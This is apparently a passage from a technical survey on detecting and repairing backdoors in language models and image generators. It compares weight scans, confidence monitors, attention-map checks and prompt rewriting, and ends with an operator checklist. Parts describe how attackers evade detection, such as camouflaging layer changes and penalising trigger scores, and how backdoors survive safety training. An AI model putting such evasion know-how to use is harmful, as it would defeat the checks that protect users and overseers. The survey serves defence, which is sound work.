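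Khilar fixed the procedure before applying it to new backdoors. The procedure identified a trigger token in 14 of 14 ordinary backdoored models, eight based on SmolLM2-360M and six on GPT-2-medium. These 14 models contain only six different triggers, each a two-word phrase at the start of the prompt. The procedure returns only one piece of the phrase, so the assessor still has to find the rest. This may be difficult because similar phrases, such as "Basalt ledger:", don't activate the backdoor.

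Every model had learned the same synthetic task about capital cities. Khilar tested the final procedure only on models with up to half a billion parameters. At 1.5 billion parameters, an earlier version without standardisation ranked a trigger word between 370th and 666th. Khilar also cites a different weight-based detector whose AUC fell from 1.00 at 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 at 7 billion, so success on small models may not carry over to large ones.

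Attackers who know the method can defeat it. In one test, the attacker trained the backdoor without changing layers 0 to 12, then made other changes to those layers as camouflage. The method found none of the 16 triggers. When the camouflage was random noise, all eight backdoors still worked perfectly. In another test, the attacker penalised high scores for the trigger during training. The method then failed on both backdoors tested, at every penalty strength, and the attack remained just as effective.

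A high score can also come from a harmless difference in training. Two of six clean models trained with a lower learning rate exceeded the detection threshold until Khilar rescaled their weight changes. The trigger also still ranked first in one model whose backdoor no longer worked. An assessor should therefore treat the recovered word as a lead and test it by running the model in isolation.

### Checking translations as users request them

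Once a model is in use, the assessor can look for real triggers in its inputs. For translation, Sun and colleagues first tried changing the input slightly, for example by deleting a word or paraphrasing the sentence. If the output then changes drastically, the original input may have contained a trigger. The test is less suitable for chatbots, because even one without a backdoor might answer "David" to "what's your name?" and "John" to "what is your name?"

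Their better method also translates backwards. A second model, trained on clean data, estimates how probable the source is, given the translation. A faithful translation makes its source fairly probable, but an unrelated planted sentence does not. The suspicion score is

$$\mathrm{Score}(x) = \frac{1}{|x|}\left|\log p(x \mid y) - \log p(x' \mid y')\right|$$

where $x$ is the input, $y$ is its translation, $x'$ is the slightly changed input, $y'$ is the new translation, and $|x|$ is the input's length. On English–German translation, the method did much better than ONION, which looks only for words that don't fit the source sentence:

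| Type of trigger | Caught by backward method | False alarms | Caught by ONION | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted nonsense word | 98% | 2% | 97% | 7% |
| Sentence structure | 95% | 3% | 58% | 40% |
| Synonyms | 93% | 4% | 67% | 37% |
| No added trigger | 90% | 14% | 55% | 47% |

The backdoors in this test were unusually strong. The researchers added one poisoned pair for every two clean ones, almost two million in total, and the payload was always the same short output, unrelated to the source. Most of the source would still be probable given a translation with one altered word, so the method would probably catch fewer attacks of that kind. Even a 2% false-alarm rate means 20,000 false alarms for every million clean sentences, so an operator needs a quick second check.

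### Watching for an unusually confident answer

ConfGuard, by Wang and colleagues (not the Wang who built the translation-data filter), monitors the probability of each token as a language model writes. In ordinary text, the probability drops at points where several words could come next. A fixed payload has few such points because the model has trained on it so often. With 10,000 training examples, a poison rate of 10% and three passes through the data, the model trains on the payload 3,000 times and on each clean example three times.

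ConfGuard raises an alarm when a model generates more than ten consecutive tokens, each with a probability above 0.99. The operator needs only the probability of each chosen token, which many commercial interfaces provide, and can run the check without a clean model or access to the model's internals.

On two question-answering datasets and one chat dataset, ConfGuard caught an average of 94.1% to 99.8% of complete payloads, depending on the model and dataset. Its false alarm rate averaged 1.4% to 18.6%. The check added 0.02 seconds to an average response time of 5.42 seconds, while ONION roughly doubled the response time and caught few of the attacks.

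The measured false-alarm rates may be lower than those for ordinary chatbots. In the question-answering data, the expected clean answer was one short sentence, often too short to contain a run of eleven confident tokens. The researchers also cut off every response at 50 tokens, and longer responses have more chances to contain such a run.

A ConfGuard alarm means that the model assigns very high probability to its next words, which could also happen when it reproduces a standard disclaimer or a famous quotation. ConfGuard can't catch a payload of ten tokens or fewer, such as a single slur or the answer "apple", and it is poorly suited to spinning and other payloads whose wording changes with the input. The main tests used a single fixed download command as the payload, and separate tests used a fixed web link and a fixed piece of web-page code.

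An operator with access to the model's internals can also monitor them. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites simple classifiers that used internal activity to detect imminent misbehaviour in models that researchers had backdoored for the purpose, with an AUC above 0.99. But *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) found that triggers for switching languages use parts of the model that normally represent the output language. A monitor that looks only for abnormal internal activity might miss them.

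### Mutation testing, an earlier approach

Mutation testing comes from software engineering, where testers introduce small faults into a program to see whether their tests detect them. In *BDMMT*, Wei, Fan and colleagues (2023) adapted it to backdoors in BERT classifiers by making 100 copies of a model with random changes to its weights or neurons. Predictions tended to vary more across the copies for clean inputs than for triggered ones, because a backdoor depends on fewer neurons.

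The researchers trained a detector to recognize this difference by first planting their own backdoors in the suspect model. The detector caught more than 89% of triggered inputs on each of three datasets, including inputs with homoglyph triggers. When the trigger was a writing style, it caught fewer, about 70% on one dataset and about 76% on another.

The full method needs three retrained models and 100 altered copies of each, so checking one input requires hundreds of predictions. This would take a lot of computation with a large language model. The method also relies on how the probability of one label changes, and a translation has no single equivalent to that label.

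### Removing the backdoor

The easiest repair is to train the suspect model further on clean data, but the evidence for it is poor. One pass through clean data left the attack success rate at 99% in Khilar's models. Several kinds of safety training also failed to remove backdoors in a 2024 study by Hubinger and colleagues, cited by Bullwinkel and colleagues, and adversarial training made the backdoors harder to detect. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites work in which a more specialised method, targeted latent adversarial training, improved backdoor removal. This method disturbs the model's internal activity while teaching it to behave well, and doesn't require knowing the trigger.

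Finding a trace of the backdoor in the weights does not show which weights to repair. When Khilar restored every scanned weight to its value in the base model, the attack still succeeded 97% of the time. The scan covers only some matrices in every other early layer, and the remaining weights were enough to keep the backdoor working. Khilar had to restore whole layers from the bottom up to disable it, and this took seven, nine and fifteen layers in three models.

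*LLM Forensics* (2026) also found, in models that switch from English to French or German, that some internal features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly but did not control the switch. Removing other features suppressed it. An assessor should therefore judge a repair by the model's behaviour, because removing the features that identify a trigger may not stop the switch.

A recovered trigger word allows a more precise repair. Khilar edited the early layers so that they no longer responded to the direction that represents that word, and compared the result with other repairs on 17 backdoored models:

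| Repair | Attack success | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 87% |
| One pass of clean training | 99% | 87% |
| Edit for the recovered word | 14% | 82% |
| Same edit for a random word | 65% | 84% |
| Removal of the general tendency to agree with users | 3% | 67% |

The edit met Khilar's standards for both safety and accuracy in 14 of the 17 models. In one of the other three, the method had selected "capital" instead of a trigger word, a serious mistake because that model answers questions about capitals.

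Deleting the recovered word from the prompt was simpler than editing the weights and slightly more effective. Across six other triggers, it reduced the attack success rate to 5%, compared with 10% for the edit, without lowering accuracy. But a deletion filter has to run everywhere people use the model, while an edit is saved in the weights. Deletion is also poorly suited to translation, because removing "Brunson" from a sentence would leave that person out of the translation.

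Blocking one word may leave other triggers active. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that words other than the original trigger could also set off harmful responses. After any repair, an assessor should test variants of the trigger as well as the original.

Another repair resets the embeddings of suspicious words. Khilar describes an earlier method for BERT, Fine-mixing, that scores how far each word's embedding has moved, adjusted for how common the word is. Trigger words scored about 0.44 and ordinary words below 0.1, so the defender could reset the few with high scores. The method can't find a backdoor if the attacker left the embeddings unchanged, as Khilar did.

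A developer who retrains from a trusted base model doesn't have to find the backdoor in the weights. Retraining costs more, though, and it requires both a clean base and clean training data. Otherwise the new model can learn the same backdoor. In the Czech–English test, an attack still succeeded 76.3% of the time after filtering and retraining. If the developer can't identify the poisoned examples, replacing the whole suspect data source is safer than filtering it.

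## Checking and repairing image generators

Most methods for finding backdoors in image generators check one prompt at a time. They can warn an operator that a user's prompt probably contains a trigger, but they can't show that a model has no backdoor, because it may have a trigger that nobody has typed yet. Many also need the model's weights or internal activity, which a customer who uses the model through a website can't access.

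### Scanning an adapter before use

Liu and Zhang avoid the need for a triggered prompt by testing every token in the vocabulary. Their scanner, described in Liu and Zhang (2026), *TokenScanner*, checks adapters for Stable Diffusion 1.5. It relies on a trace that training leaves behind. Every poisoned caption contains the trigger, so training keeps adjusting the adapter in response to nearly the same embedding, $\bar{h}_t$. The adjustments add up to roughly

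$$\Delta W \approx -\eta \left(\sum_{i=1}^{n} \delta_i\right) \bar{h}_t^{\top}$$

where $\Delta W$ is the adapter's change to a weight matrix, $\eta$ is the learning rate, $n$ is the number of poisoned examples and $\delta_i$ is the error signal from example $i$. Multiplying $\Delta W$ by a token's embedding $h$ gives a result proportional to $\bar{h}_t^{\top} h$, which should be larger for the trigger than for unrelated tokens.

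The scan has five steps:

1. Put each of CLIP's roughly 49,000 tokens into four templates, such as "a photo of" followed by the token.
2. Measure how strongly the adapter changes the denoiser's keys and values for that token. If the adapter also alters the text encoder, measure how far the token's embedding moves.
3. For the denoiser, divide the sum of the five highest scores by the sum of the twenty highest. The ratio is 0.25 if all twenty are equal, and rises if a few tokens stand out. For the text encoder, take the single highest score.
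4. Compare the results with those of harmless adapters, and flag the suspect if it falls in roughly the top tenth.
5. List the highest-scoring tokens as candidate triggers.

The scanner flagged 96.55% of 840 backdoored adapters and 10.95% of 840 popular public ones. A stricter threshold cut false alarms to 5.24% but lowered detection to 84.29%. In 99.4% of the backdoored adapters, at least one of the top five candidates was part of the trigger. Excluding model loading, a scan takes 0.4 seconds, or 3.4 seconds if it includes the text encoder.

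All the attacks in this test used particular words or characters as triggers. The scanner could easily miss a trigger defined by meaning or sentence structure, because no single token would stand out. Harmless adapters often teach the model a keyword for their subject, which may explain some of the false alarms.

### Attention maps that look alike

Cross-attention gives each token in a prompt a map of where it influences the picture. For "a boat on a lake", the map for "boat" normally differs from the map for "lake". Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found in *T2IShield* that a trigger can make the other tokens' maps take on the shape of its own map. A trigger that determines the whole scene has to override the other words, which changes their maps.

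The simpler of their two tests measures how much the maps differ from one another:

$$F = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L} \lVert M^{(i)} - \bar{M} \rVert_F$$

Here $M^{(i)}$ is the map for token $i$, averaged over the denoising steps, $\bar{M}$ is the average of all $L$ maps, and the norm is the square root of the summed squared differences. A value below 2.5 counts as suspicious. The other test uses a covariance matrix to describe how the maps vary together, then applies a classifier trained on 3,000 triggered and 3,000 ordinary prompts.

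They tested both on Stable Diffusion 1.4, with triggers and targets that the classifier had not seen:

| Test | Attack | Triggered prompts caught | Alerts that were real | Implied false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | Struppek and colleagues' encoder attack | 97.8% | 92.5% | 8% |
| Simple | VillanDiffusion | 95.8% | 66.1% | 49% |
| Covariance | Struppek and colleagues' encoder attack | 85.8% | 96.6% | 3% |
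| Covariance | VillanDiffusion | 95.0% | 80.2% | 23% |

The last column assumes equal numbers of triggered and ordinary prompts for each attack, as in the test set overall. Either test adds less than 0.04 seconds to the 14 seconds it takes to generate a picture. However, the maps cover all 50 denoising steps, so the operator doesn't get the result until the picture is finished.

To find the trigger in a flagged prompt, T2IShield splits the prompt in half and generates a picture from each half. It keeps a half whose picture resembles the one from the full prompt, and repeats this until one token remains. If neither half gives a similar picture, it treats the alert as a false alarm. The search takes about 39 seconds per prompt, and its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 86.4%. A two-word trigger could defeat the search, because a split between the words would leave neither half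 with the full trigger.

T2IShield works poorly on backdoors that change only part of a picture. If a trigger turns a dog in a garden into a cat, the words describing the garden can keep their usual attention maps. *PEPPER* (Chew, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the maps do not merge under Textual Inversion or EvilEdit. In *BlackMirror*'s tests on eight backdoor settings (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026), T2IShield flagged an average of 43.2% of triggered prompts and 45.3% of ordinary ones, which is no better than guessing.

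### Neuron activity and scaled attention

NaviT2I, which Zhai and colleagues published in 2025, uses the activity of the model's neurons. According to *Scaling Exposes the Trigger*, it hides one token at a time, measures how much the activity changes in the early denoising steps, and adjusts the result for how much hiding the token changes the prompt's meaning. A token is suspicious if it has far more effect than its meaning can explain, with the threshold set from ordinary prompts.

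*Scaling Exposes the Trigger* (April 2026) introduces a method that disturbs the attention and watches the response. It multiplies the attention scores by a factor $\lambda$:

$$R^{\lambda} = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\lambda\, \frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right) V$$

With $\lambda = 1$, the model works normally. A larger $\lambda$ concentrates attention on the strongest tokens, and a smaller one spreads it out. A case with only two tokens shows what determines the response. If their scores are $a$ and $b$, their shares of attention are $p_1$ and $p_2$, and their values are $v_1$ and $v_2$, then near $\lambda = 1$ the output changes at the rate

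$$\frac{dR^{\lambda}}{d\lambda} = p_1 p_2\,(a-b)(v_1 - v_2)$$

A backdoor can alter the scores or the values, so a triggered prompt responds differently. The response may be stronger or weaker than normal, depending on the attack. The method therefore learns the normal range:

1. Run the first five denoising steps normally and record the cross-attention outputs.
2. Repeat them with $\lambda$ set to 0.2, 0.3, 7, 10 and 20, and measure how far each output moves from the normal one.
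3. Train a small network on 1,000 ordinary prompts so that their measurements fall close together, inside a sphere.
4. Flag any new prompt that falls outside the sphere.

If each value of $\lambda$ needs a separate run, the check calls the denoiser about 30 times, compared with 50 times to generate a complete image in the T2IShield experiments.

The table gives the AUC (50% is no better than guessing) for this method and three others on Stable Diffusion 1.4. DAA is a later method from T2IShield's developers that tracks how attention changes from step to step.

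| Attack | T2IShield, covariance | DAA, better version | NaviT2I | Scaled attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Struppek and colleagues' encoder attack | 99.9% | 96.0% | 99.9% | 99.6% |
| VillanDiffusion | 96.1% | 82.0% | 99.5% | 99.6% |
| BadT2I | 99.8% | 97.3% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| EvilEdit | 45.0% | 76.6% | 70.8% | 83.4% |
| Sentence structure as trigger | 5.5% | 78.3% | 54.9% | 92.9% |
| Average | 69.3% | 86.0% | 85.0% | 95.1% |

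T2IShield's 5.5% means that it nearly always rated the triggered prompts as less suspicious than the ordinary ones.

The new method's average is impressive, but its yes-or-no decisions were much weaker, with an accuracy of 65.1% on EvilEdit and 64.9% on the sentence-structure attack, where guessing would give 50%. Its scores separated the two kinds of prompt fairly well, but the learned boundary between them was in the wrong place.

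The results are also worryingly sensitive to the settings. With 800 ordinary prompts for training instead of 1,000, the average AUC fell to 61.8%, and with 1,200 it fell to 44.5%. Using seven denoising steps instead of the default gave 68.3%. There is no obvious reason why 200 more ordinary prompts should ruin a detector. An operator who has no known triggered prompts can't tell whether a chosen setting works, so 95.1% is probably optimistic for a new model.

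*Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics for Backdoor Defense in Text-to-Image Models* (September 2026) also presents a detector that learns only from ordinary prompts. The detector summarises the attention, the latent image and the estimated noise at each step, and a small model is trained to predict the next summary. A large prediction error suggests a trigger. If the model's error on normal behaviour is at most $\eta_t$ and the backdoor shifts the summary by $\delta_t$, the error is at most $\eta_t$ for an ordinary prompt and at least $\lVert\delta_t\rVert - \eta_t$ for a triggered one. The two errors are therefore certain to differ only if $\lVert\delta_t\rVert$ is more than $2\eta_t$, and a backdoor with a subtle effect may fall below that limit. The experiments cover Stable Diffusion 1.5, SDXL, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and PixArt-α, a wider range than most detectors have been tested on.

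### With only prompts and pictures

UFID, an earlier detector for people without access to the model's internals, makes small changes to a prompt, generates a picture from each version and checks how similar the pictures are. Very similar pictures suggest a backdoor. This works when the trigger always produces one fixed image, as with VillanDiffusion, where UFID's AUC was 99.9% in the *Scaling Exposes the Trigger* experiments. If a backdoor swaps an object or changes a style, the rest of the picture can still vary, so triggered pictures look as diverse as ordinary ones. UFID's AUC was 28.7% on BadT2I and 49.0% on EvilEdit.

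BlackMirror looks for one detail that keeps departing from the prompt while everything else varies. For a backdoor that replaces an object, it works as follows:

1. A language model lists the objects in the prompt.
2. A vision-language model lists the objects in the picture several times, and BlackMirror keeps those that appear in at least half of the lists.
3. Objects in both the prompt and the picture count as safe. Extra and missing objects are suspicious.
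4. BlackMirror removes some of the safe objects from the prompt and generates five new pictures. The trigger should still be in the prompt, because it isn't one of the safe objects.
5. For each suspicious object, the vision-language model answers whether it is in each new picture. BlackMirror averages the model's confidence over the five pictures:

$$s(o) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s^{(i)}(o)$$

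Here $s^{(i)}(o)$ is the model's probability that object $o$ is in picture $i$, and $N$ is 5. For a missing object, BlackMirror uses the probability that the object is absent. It flags the prompt if any object scores above 0.999. This test is strict, since a confidence of 0.99 on one picture and 1 on the other four averages only 0.998. BlackMirror runs similar checks for added patches and styles alongside this one.

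On Stable Diffusion 1.5, with half of the prompts triggered, Li and colleagues report these averages over eight settings:

| Detector | Access | Triggered prompts caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlackMirror | Prompts and pictures | 95.42% | 15.09% |
| UFID | Prompts and pictures | 79.55% | 48.78% |
| NaviT2I | Weights | 84.75% | 9.27% |

The repeated pictures are needed because generators often add a tree or leave out an umbrella for harmless reasons. Without steps 4 and 5, the false-alarm rate was 93.06%.

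The paper's text reports a false alarm rate below 5% for attacks that replace objects, but its table lists 14.29% for BadT2I and 10.34% for EvilEdit. These percentages also suggest that the rates were measured on small groups of prompts. For example, 3 false alarms among 29 prompts would give 10.34%, with a Wilson interval from about 4% to 26%.

BlackMirror needs far more computation than the checks on internal activity. It generates five extra pictures for every prompt and verifies about three suspicious details, so running the service would take roughly six times as much computation if every request were checked. But it also identifies the object or style that keeps appearing, which gives an investigator something to search for.

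### How many alerts are real?

Half of the prompts in these tests contained a trigger, which would be extraordinary on a real service. Suppose that a service receives 100,000 prompts, of which one in a thousand is triggered, and that BlackMirror performs at its reported averages:

| | Prompts | Alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Triggered | 100 | 100 × 0.9542 ≈ 95 |
| Ordinary | 99,900 | 99,900 × 0.1509 ≈ 15,075 |
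| Total | 100,000 | about 15,170 |

Only 95 of about 15,170 alerts are real, or one in 159. In general, the share of real alerts is

$$\frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}$$

where $\pi$ is the share of triggered prompts, $r$ is the detection rate and $f$ is the false-alarm rate. With $\pi = 0.5$, the same detector would be right 86% of the time. A service that blocked every flagged prompt would turn away about 15% of its honest requests.

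The alerts are still useful as a group. If the 95 real alerts share an odd character or lead to the same unrequested object, they will form a cluster that harmless mistakes are unlikely to produce. The operator should count repeated words, characters and objects among the flagged prompts instead of reading the alerts one by one.

### Rewording the prompt

An operator can also reword every prompt before the model receives it, without having to identify suspicious ones. In *Defending Text-to-image Diffusion Models*, Chew, Lu and colleagues (2024) used a dictionary to turn lookalike characters back into Latin letters. They then replaced some words with synonyms or translations, and added, deleted or swapped a few letters. If the trigger is "beautiful car", the prompt might become "pretty car", which no longer matches the trigger but still produces a car.

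On Stable Diffusion 1.4, this reduced the success rate of Struppek and colleagues' attack and of Textual Inversion from 100% to 0%. VillanDiffusion still succeeded 28% of the time with the trigger "latte coffee" and 30% with "mignneko". The image-quality score FID, where lower is better, improved on ordinary captions.

The team's later tests were less favourable. Against EvilEdit with the trigger "mb pen", the same method left an attack success rate of 63% when measured with CLIP and 32% when measured with GPT-4o. FID rose from 12.05 without a defence to 85.11. Changing letters at random can also turn "cat" into "car" or "pen" into "pan", so the defence itself can give the user the wrong picture.

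Replacing words with synonyms had no effect on that trigger, even when the researchers replaced every word they could. A backdoor can also affect phrases close to the trigger in the embedding space, so "pretty neko" ("neko" is Japanese for "cat") still produced the zebra that the attacker had tied to "beautiful cat". PEPPER therefore has GPT-4.1 substitute words that differ in meaning but describe something that looks the same, such as "beige beverage" for "latte", and lengthen the prompt slightly with harmless details.

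Longer prompts weaken some attacks by themselves, so the results need a comparison without PEPPER. These are attack success rates with CLIP as the judge:

| Attack and trigger | Short prompt, no defence | Short prompt, PEPPER | Long prompt, no defence | Long prompt, PEPPER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Struppek and colleagues, Armenian o | 100% | 0% | 67% | 0% |
| Textual Inversion, "beautiful car" | 100% | 0% | 30% | 0% |
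| EvilEdit, "beautiful cat" | 100% | 32% | 2% | 3% |
| VillanDiffusion, "latte coffee" | 97% | 100% | 100% | 81% |

EvilEdit had already failed on long prompts without PEPPER, so its low figure there doesn't show that PEPPER works. Chew and colleagues suggest that extra words compete with the trigger for attention. If 5 tokens shared attention equally, each would get 20%, and with 25 tokens each would get 4%. But Stable Diffusion pads every prompt to the same length, so this explanation works only if the new words attract more attention than the padding they replace. It also doesn't explain why "latte coffee" succeeded more often in long prompts.

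PEPPER noticeably reduces fidelity. With short prompts, it raised FID from 12.71 to 27.03 for the model with Struppek and colleagues' backdoor, and from 21.60 to 50.38 for the model with EvilEdit's "beautiful cat" backdoor. The researchers attribute most of this to changes in composition and lighting, but some rewrites change the subject. "A photo of sks", which contains a nonsense trigger, was rewritten to describe a photograph of rifles. Operators who use PEPPER should show users the rewritten prompt. Rewriting with Qwen3-8B, a small open model, gave protection similar to rewriting with GPT-4.1, so operators can run it on their own computers.

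A trigger defined by meaning may survive rewriting, because a good rewrite must keep the scene the user wants. Chen and colleagues, who used a cat chasing a butterfly as a trigger, argue that existing checks on prompts are much less effective against such triggers. PEPPER's tests did not include a trigger defined by meaning.

### Erasing the trigger

Once an investigator knows the trigger, the model's owner can try to erase it as a concept. T2IShield does this by editing the weights so that the model treats the trigger like an empty prompt. Its developers compared two existing editing methods, ReFACT, which changes the text encoder, and UCE, which changes the denoiser's cross-attention. They used 16 triggers with 100 prompts each:

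| Repair | Attack success | Similarity to the correct picture | Time per repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 0.52 | – |
| UCE | 20% | 0.53 | 5 seconds |
| ReFACT | 1% | 0.85 | 63 seconds |

UCE shows why attack success is a poor measure of repair. It stopped most of the attacks, but the images generated after the repair were hardly closer to what the user wanted than the attacker's images had been. For three of the triggers, the attack success rate stayed at 100%. Wang and colleagues suggest that triggers such as a single odd letter are hard to isolate in cross-attention because they have little meaning of their own.

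ReFACT also stopped VillanDiffusion, whose backdoor is in the denoiser, because the edited text encoder no longer passes the trigger on. The denoiser still has its backdoor, so the attack will probably return if someone reinstalls the original encoder.

The 1% figure also applies only if the investigator has already found the right trigger. When Chew and colleagues tested T2IShield's complete defence on short prompts, Struppek and colleagues' attack still succeeded 52% of the time with one trigger and 71% with another, and Textual Inversion succeeded 100% and 93% of the time.

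Erasing the trigger may not undo the semantic drift in trigger-free prompts. *When Backdoors Go Beyond Triggers* argues that erasure mainly changes how the encoder handles the trigger itself. For a prompt $x$ without the trigger,

$$f_{\text{mit}}(x) \approx f_{\text{bd}}(x)$$

where $f_{\text{mit}}$ is the repaired encoder and $f_{\text{bd}}$ the backdoored one. The reasoning is plausible, but it is an argument about what the edit aims to do, not a measurement of a repaired encoder. T2IShield's similarity scores don't settle the question either, because they cover only prompts that contained a trigger.

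An owner with a clean encoder can test a repair by encoding a few hundred prompts near the backdoor's target with the clean, backdoored and repaired encoders, then comparing the drift scores before and after the repair. This comparison also shows whether the repair caused new drift.

### Realigning or replacing the component

*When Backdoors Go Beyond Triggers* proposes a broader repair, which trains the backdoored encoder to match a clean one on many different prompts while keeping prompts with similar meanings close together. Like the method that plants the backdoor, this repair uses the clean encoder as the teacher. But a backdoored encoder already matches the clean one on most ordinary captions, so training on them would do little to change its response to the trigger. The training prompts should include the trigger, if the owner knows it, and many prompts near the attacker's target.

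Realignment also requires a clean encoder, and an owner who has one can usually just install it, because a verified original has no drift and no hidden response to the trigger. Realignment makes sense mainly when the owner wants to keep useful fine-tuning, though pulling the encoder back toward the original may undo some of it.

Replacing a component removes a backdoor only if the backdoor is in that component. A new text encoder removes Struppek and colleagues' backdoor, but not EvilEdit or VillanDiffusion, which alter the denoiser. Replacing a customised denoiser also removes whatever it had learned, such as an art style. The owner would have to retrain the replacement on checked data or accept a less thorough repair.

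Further fine-tuning does not reliably remove a backdoor. In the Hydra experiments by Wang and colleagues, it weakened the backdoor only gradually, and training an adapter weakened it less than training all the parameters did.

### An order of work for a host or deployer

A host distributes models and adapters made by other people, while a deployer runs one system for its users. Both can follow the same order, starting with checks that take little compute and don't require a trigger.

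1. Compare the text encoders, tokenizer, denoiser and code with the publisher's originals. Replace any component that has changed without a good reason. Record the reason for every change that remains.
2. Scan each adapter on its own, before anyone merges it into a model. For a flagged adapter, generate pictures with each of the top five candidate tokens, with the adapter on and off. Ten pictures per token would take about 12 minutes with the adapter on, at the speed measured for T2IShield, and as long again with it off.
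3. Test the exact combination of components that users will run. A host can't predict every combination, so it should publish checksums and list the components it tested.
4. Before relying on a detector, run it on the service's own ordinary prompts to measure its false-alarm rate. Then plant a harmless backdoor in a private copy of the model to check that the detector works at the chosen settings.
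5. In use, run a check on internal activity for every prompt, and keep BlackMirror for flagged prompts and complaints. A deployer without access to the weights can run BlackMirror on a random sample as well. Save the exact characters of each flagged prompt.
6. Look for words, characters or objects that recur among the alerts. Test each candidate on the suspect model and a clean copy with the same random seeds.
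7. If the test confirms a backdoor, take the model or adapter out of service. A host should also warn people who have downloaded it, because they may have merged it into other models.
8. Replace the affected component with a verified original. If none exists, erase the trigger as a temporary measure and reword incoming prompts.
9. Repeat the tests with the original trigger, variants of it and trigger-free prompts near the attacker's target. Return the system to service only if its pictures match the prompts in all three groups about as well as a clean model's do.
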